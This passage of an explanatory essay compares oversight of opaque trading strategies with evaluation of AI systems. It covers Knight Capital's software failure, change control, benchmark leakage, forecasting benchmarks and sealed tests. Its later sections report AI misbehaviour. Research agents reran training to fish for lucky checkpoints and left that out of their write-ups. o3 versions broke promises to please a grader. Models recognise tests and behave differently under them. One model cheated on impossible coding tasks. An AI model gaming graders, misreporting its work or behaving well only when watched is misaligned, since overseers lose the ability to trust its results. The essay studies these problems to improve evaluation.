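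Comparing managers with their peers to decide whom to keep raised accuracy modestly, to 59.5%. Among managers who had beaten their closest peers, and whose peers had good long-term records, 62.1% recovered if the whole peer group had been doing badly when the alarm went off, compared with 40.7% if it hadn't. This is an asset manager's test of its own method, but it suggests that a loss shared with similar strategies is more likely to be temporary.

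If a loss comes from many funds selling the same positions at once, a stop rule can make a temporary loss permanent, as it would have for a fund that sold everything just before the rebound in August 2007. But a fund that keeps its positions can also lose more.

Before trading starts, the committee should write into its plan how the firm will respond to different problems. If live orders don't match the orders the backtest would have placed on the same days, the firm should stop trading at once, because something is probably broken. If the orders match but similar strategies are also losing money, the firm could stop adding positions and gradually reduce the existing ones. If only this strategy is losing money, the case for closing it is stronger. The firm can choose among these responses only if it has borrowed little enough that its lenders won't force it to sell.

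An emergency stop should also have two separate settings. One cancels outstanding orders and blocks new ones, which is usually safe when software fails. The other sells everything, which can be very expensive if many funds are doing the same.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. It was conventional software rather than a learned strategy, but an opaque strategy depends on the same kind of system to trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013):

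1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and didn't retest the function.
2. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last. No second person checked.
3. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading opened on August 1, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer knew when to stop.
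4. From 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and bets of $3.15 billion against others.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

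Knight's staff then made the problem worse. While the system was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began running the old function too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. A rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards would have stopped the trading without anyone having to understand the fault.

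Knight had also missed an earlier chance to fix its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Two Sigma's altered models

Knight changed its software by mistake, but an employee can also change an approved strategy deliberately. In January 2025, Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment firm, agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle SEC charges. The SEC found that the firm had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. It also found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

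The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that the employee, Jian Wu, secretly changed at least 14 of his models, beginning in November 2021, so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and that he received millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Wu, who also faces criminal charges, had told the firm that his models made unique forecasts. If the allegations are true, the changes began more than two and a half years after colleagues had noticed the weaknesses.

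Copied forecasts can make a firm's positions larger and more concentrated than it intends, because the firm counts one forecast as several independent ones. Even if nobody can explain the models, the firm can check whether supposedly different ones have started to make similar forecasts.

Change control could have caught both problems. When the committee approves a strategy, the firm can calculate a fingerprint of its code and settings, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. Before trading starts, separate software compares the fingerprint on every server with the approved one and blocks trading if they differ. This would have flagged Knight's eighth server, and would also flag unauthorised changes to a model's settings, provided that the person making them can't alter the approved fingerprint.

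Retraining also changes a learned strategy, so it needs this control more often. If the firm retrains its strategy every month, each version should pass the same tests before it trades. If the strategy uses a language model from an outside company, the firm should specify a fixed version, since the supplier may otherwise replace the model without the committee noticing.

### Who should judge the strategy

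Wu's alleged motive shows why reviewers shouldn't profit from a strategy's approval. AI agents that propose and judge their own strategies raise a similar problem. Qu and colleagues compared a statistical test that the agents couldn't alter with three laxer tests modelled on common practice.

In trials lasting seven to ten years on Chinese stock data, the fixed test approved an average of 11.7 signals whose edge proved too small to cover trading costs. The laxer tests approved 86 to 196 when a simple program proposed the signals, and 37 to 78 when a language model did. Part of the gap arose because the fixed test made its decisions later, using more of the data on which it was scored. When Qu and colleagues counted only the days after approval, the laxer tests still approved more poor signals than the fixed test, 5 to 11 times as many from the simple program and 2.6 to 4.9 times as many from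 the language model.

A committee may not need such an elaborate test. Waiting 500 days and then correcting for the number of candidates worked nearly as well when signals were clearly good or bad, though it was four times less accurate when many signals had small edges. The simpler method also produced a better portfolio.

### What regulators require

Regulators ask for more explanation from banks that use models than from firms that trade by algorithm.

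The main US guidance for banks was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026 with the guidance described at the start. The new guidance allows other evidence for some models where studying the theory is less practical. If a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices.

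Because the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, a bank trading with a language model has to rely on its general risk management. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, lets banks count poor interpretability as a reason to rate a model as more complex, and more complex models should get closer scrutiny. The regulator also expects independent validation, and lists restrictions on a model's use among the ways to manage its weaknesses. A bank can therefore use a model it can't fully explain, but has to do more to justify and control it.

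Trading rules rely much more on limits. The US market access rule requires brokers to block mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits, and their chief executives to certify the controls each year. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under this rule, according to the SEC (2013).

European Union rules in force since 2018, which the UK largely kept after leaving, require firms to test trading algorithms and set limits on their orders and positions before using them. Firms must also monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Regulators can ask a firm to describe its strategies, and its compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but the firm doesn't have to explain why an algorithm made a particular trade. An unprofitable strategy could meet all these requirements,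 because the rules are meant to prevent disorderly trading rather than losses.

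## Using the procedure on AI systems outside markets

Suppose a development bank uses an AI adviser to choose which building projects to fund. The adviser recommends funding the projects it predicts will finish on time and rejecting the rest. About half of such projects finish on time, and the bank finds out about nine months later whether each one did. The adviser gives sensible reasons, but nobody can tell whether those reasons explain its recommendations, so the bank has to judge it mainly by how often it is right.

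### How many decisions the bank needs

An adviser that guesses will be right 50% of the time. To distinguish it from one with accuracy $p$, the bank needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_1 + \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,z_2}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent decisions. Here $z_1$ is 1.645 if the bank accepts a 5% chance of approving a guesser, and $z_2$ is 0.842 if it wants an 80% chance of approving a good adviser. If a good adviser is right 55% of the time, $n$ is about 620.

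If the developer tried 20 versions and offered the best, this test is too easy to pass. If all 20 were guessing independently, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% by 20 to correct for this raises $z_1$ to 2.807 and $n$ to about 1,330.

At ten applications a week, 620 decisions would take 62 weeks. The last outcomes would take another nine months, so the bank would wait almost two years for its answer, or more than three years if it needed 1,330 decisions. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the old version's record might be of little use in judging the new one.

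Both figures hold only if the decisions are independent, but projects in one city share weather, builders and a permit office. If the applications come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between the adviser's results within each group, ten decisions provide only as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The bank would then need about 1,740 decisions instead of 620.

An investor who decides against a stock can still look up its price a year later. But if the bank rejects a project, nobody may ever build it, and then the bank can't tell whether the rejection was a mistake. The bank could record the adviser's recommendations for a while without following them, which is similar to paper trading. It could also fund a random sample of the projects the adviser rejects, though this will cost money if the adviser is good.

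### The checks and the data they need

Each earlier check has a counterpart for the adviser:

| Check | What the bank should examine | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | Number of independent decisions | Dated recommendations and outcomes |
| Number of attempts | Models, prompts and settings the developer tried | An automatic log of every test |
| Leakage | Whether the adviser could have seen the outcomes | Training cutoff, search history, and files as they stood on each date |
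| New data | Accuracy after the developer fixed the system | Sealed cases or new applications |
| Simple alternatives | Loan officers, a short checklist, always giving the commonest answer | Their answers on the same applications |
| Rare large losses | Approvals that could cost far more than the rest earn | The cost of each error, and invented extreme cases |
| Crowding | Other banks making the same mistakes | Other models' answers on the same applications |
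| Explanation | Which facts change the recommendation | Reruns with those facts removed |
| Limits | How much the adviser can commit, and when to stop using it | Live results and a fingerprint of the approved version |

Accuracy alone can hide rare large losses, because it counts every error equally. Suppose an approved project normally earns the bank $100,000, but one in 500 collapses and costs it $60 million. The bank would lose about $20,000 per approval on average. If the adviser approved 310 of the 620 projects in the trial, there would be a 54% chance that none of them collapsed.

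### Choosing the best of many versions

AI companies have also reported the best of many attempts. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks language models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release.

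To see how much luck could affect the scores, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. By the earlier formula for many attempts, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their average.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company has good reason to release the higher-scoring version, since it may be better, but its published score will still include some luck. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's organisers disputed parts of the study.

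AI agents can inflate their own results in a similar way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. After allowing for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

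Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but they could exclude the false gains because they had records of the agents' work.

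The bank should therefore have software count the attempts, as Gencay did for trading strategies, instead of relying on what the developer or the AI system reports.

### Answers the system may already know

Epoch AI's test also shows how leakage can be mistaken for progress. The test included two newer models whose training data probably contained the paper describing the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of the human one, without crediting the source. Anyone who saw only the scores could have concluded that Astra was better at inventing methods, when it had probably reproduced this one from its training data.

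FutureSearch, a forecasting company, checks for leakage by reading the searches that models make when forecasting past events. If a model searches for a name that wasn't yet in the news on the forecast date, it may have been trained on the outcome. The company found no such terms in a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches. But it couldn't rule out that Opus 5 searched more effectively because its training ended closer to the events, even if it wasn't trained on their outcomes.

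The bank should test the adviser on projects whose outcomes came after its training data ended. It should also remove later additions from the files, since a letter asking for more time would reveal that a project was late.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) is an example of a sealed test. Mathematicians supplied ten problems whose solutions they had found but not made public. Each AI system got one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The systems could not remember the solutions or try repeatedly, but ten problems are too few for a precise ranking. A system that can solve 60% of such problems would solve four to eight of the ten about 90% of the time.

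New questions can also be too similar to the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. An adviser tuned on one city's projects might likewise do well on next year's applications from that city but badly elsewhere.

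### What AI forecasters add to the price they can see

A high accuracy rate means little if the questions are easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If 90% of the bank's projects finished on time, an adviser that always predicted on-time completion would be right 90% of the time.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket. For these questions, forecasters can see the site's current forecast, which works like a market price.

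Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked whether forecasters did better than someone who just copied that price. On the benchmark's scale for these questions, always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores 70.9. The benchmark's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Similarly, Wang's trading agents got most of their returns from known exposures.

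Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than copying. None did significantly better after a correction for 527 tests. The AI system Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison group, though their result comes from only 57 questions in one 2024 round. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked highly, probably on many of the same questions.

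AI systems can match superforecasters even if neither clearly beats the market. Most decisions have no market price, so a system can also be useful without beating one. The bank should compare its adviser with the loan officers it would otherwise rely on.

A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the difference could easily be luck.

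Either team could still be modestly better, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. A true lead of 6 points would be like giving an outcome that happened a 64% chance instead of 60%. The bots have clearly improved, though. They trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and luck can't easily explain so large a change.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more forecasters doesn't remove the need to choose good ones.

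### Copies and replays

The bank can run tests that a fund investor can't. An investor sees one history of a manager's decisions and can't find out what the manager would have done if one fact had been different. The bank can give identical copies of its adviser the same application, changing only the builder's name or the order of the documents. If the recommendation changes, the bank has found a problem without waiting nine months.

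Repeated runs can also show which recommendations are unstable. If the adviser approves an application in 55 of 100 runs, the bank should send it to a loan officer, since a single run would have been close to a coin toss.

Copies make it much easier to compare two versions. Suppose the old version is right 50% of the time, the new one is right 55% of the time, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of applications. To detect the improvement with the same error rates as before, the bank needs about 370 applications if both versions judge the same ones, or about 1,230 per version if each judges different ones.

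But running 1,000 copies on one application gives the bank only one outcome. All 1,000 could be wrong for the same reason, such as an outdated building code, and other models may make the same error.

The bank can also plant applications with known answers, such as one whose building permit has already expired. These show immediately whether the adviser detects a particular problem, but they may be easier than real applications, and the adviser might recognise them as tests.

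### Checking forecasts against each other

Evaluators can check forecasts for contradictions before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the adviser gives a project a 60% chance of finishing on time and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance of finishing late. The probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more. It would also be a mistake for the adviser to give a project a higher chance of finishing by June than by September.

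In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured such contradictions by how much a bettor could gain from them without risk. If the adviser bought bets at its own stated odds, it would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the project is on time, and 55 cents for one that returns $1 if it is late. The seller would collect $1.15 and owe $1, for a certain profit of 15 cents. They found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, so an overseer can use consistency as a sign of quality before the outcomes are known.

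Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. An adviser that gave every project a 50% chance of finishing on time and a 50% chance of being late would pass the first check, but its forecasts would be useless for choosing between projects. Developers could also train a model to be consistent without making it more accurate, which would weaken the connection that Paleka and colleagues found.

A good system can fail these checks too. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that a chess program far stronger than any person sometimes evaluated equivalent positions very differently. An inconsistency proves that the system made a mistake, but the bank still needs outcomes to know whether the loan officers would do better.

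### When a system can respond to being tested

A fixed trading rule makes the same decision from the same prices whether or not anyone is testing it, but other systems can behave differently during a test. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen cars that switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests but emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests would have given the same false result. University researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

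Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, but an AI system might learn something similar in training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models will behave identically and get the same scores.

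Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved at different points in its training:

1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
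3. They gave both copies programming tasks in which the model had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

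Later versions also tended to favour the grader in 14 sets of programming tests, where the disagreement was usually about harmless matters such as coding style. When other parties disagreed, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed much less during training.

The versions of o3 in this study had no safety training, so the results don't show that released models break promises this often. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent, since the earlier version broke its promise less often after reading either set than it did before. But the copies differed only in which documents they had read, so the 78-point difference is good evidence that the later version's behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader.

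There is also evidence that models recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1. Those models are old now, and newer ones may be better.

Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and sided with the users. Because they picked the example by hand, it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a model that seems to put users first may only be giving the answer it expects the testers to want.

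An evaluator can also reveal a test by accident. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI research agent that puts the purpose of a test in a file name that the model being tested can see.

### Why passing recognised tests shows so little

The American fund manager Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with other clients' money. For years, clients could withdraw their money with a good return, so the business looked sound. In late 2008, they asked for about $7 billion back, and he couldn't pay. The thousands of earlier withdrawals had shown only that he could pay when few clients asked.

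In the same way, tests that a model recognises show only how it behaves when it expects a check. Suppose the bank's adviser would behave badly in 5% of cases when it didn't expect a check, and never when it did. If it couldn't recognise tests, 59 of them would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognised 99% of tests, even 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of catching it. A bank that initially saw a 10% chance that its adviser was like this would still see a chance of about 6% after the adviser passed 1,000 tests.

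Reviewing 100 real decisions afterwards would catch the same adviser more than 99% of the time, as long as nothing in its inputs indicated that a review was coming and the reviewers could recognise bad behaviour. The bank should therefore spend much of its effort on random reviews of real decisions. It should also keep its limits on how much money the adviser can commit, because these work even if the tests have missed something.

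### Where answers are quick and clear

AI systems can be easier to judge than trading strategies because many AI tasks have answers that a computer can check within minutes, and developers can repeat them thousands of times. With about 440 independent tasks, perhaps run overnight, a company could distinguish a programming system that solves 80% of its tasks from one that solves 75%.

When a check is completely reliable, the number of attempts doesn't matter. If an AI system makes 10,000 attempts at a proof and a computer verifies one, that proof is as good as if the system had found it on the first try. A backtest can't verify a trading strategy this way.

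How much of the procedure an overseer needs therefore depends on the task:

| Task | When a clear answer arrives | Which lessons from finance apply |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof that a computer can check | Within minutes | Very few, as long as the proof addresses the right question |
| Repairing software | Minutes to hours | Mainly leakage and weak tests |
| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | The next day | Counting attempts, simple alternatives and correlated results |
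| Recommending building projects | Months later | Nearly all of them |
| Judging whether a more capable AI system is safe | Possibly too late to prevent harm | All of them, but they may not be enough |

Even quick checks can be wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers, cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, came from weak tests or leaked answers. It also concludes that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. A system that makes 200 decisions and fails gets the same mark whether it made one mistake or 50.

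Good results on checkable tasks may also be weak evidence of how well a system does other work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. They tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average.

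### Where people can't reliably judge the answer

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge. Their main example is using AI agents to research whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous system by putting it in charge of something important, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system.

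Training on human approval could make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an AI system's research reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch only the obvious ones. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, reviewers will find 8 errors instead of 80, but they will miss the 18 subtle errors that remain.

Bowkis and colleagues support this concern mostly with arguments rather than measurements. They cite high rates of bad behaviour in some recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time. But evaluators caught these cases, so these rates don't show how common undetected errors are. Human research contains errors too, and later work often corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous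 system before anyone finds the error.

They also warn against treating related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly clear it is 1 in 100,000. But suppose all five rely on the system not recognising that it is being tested. If there is a 10% chance that it does recognise this and behaves well only for that reason, the chance that all five wrongly clear it is at least 10%, and adding more tests of the same kind would not bring it below 10%.
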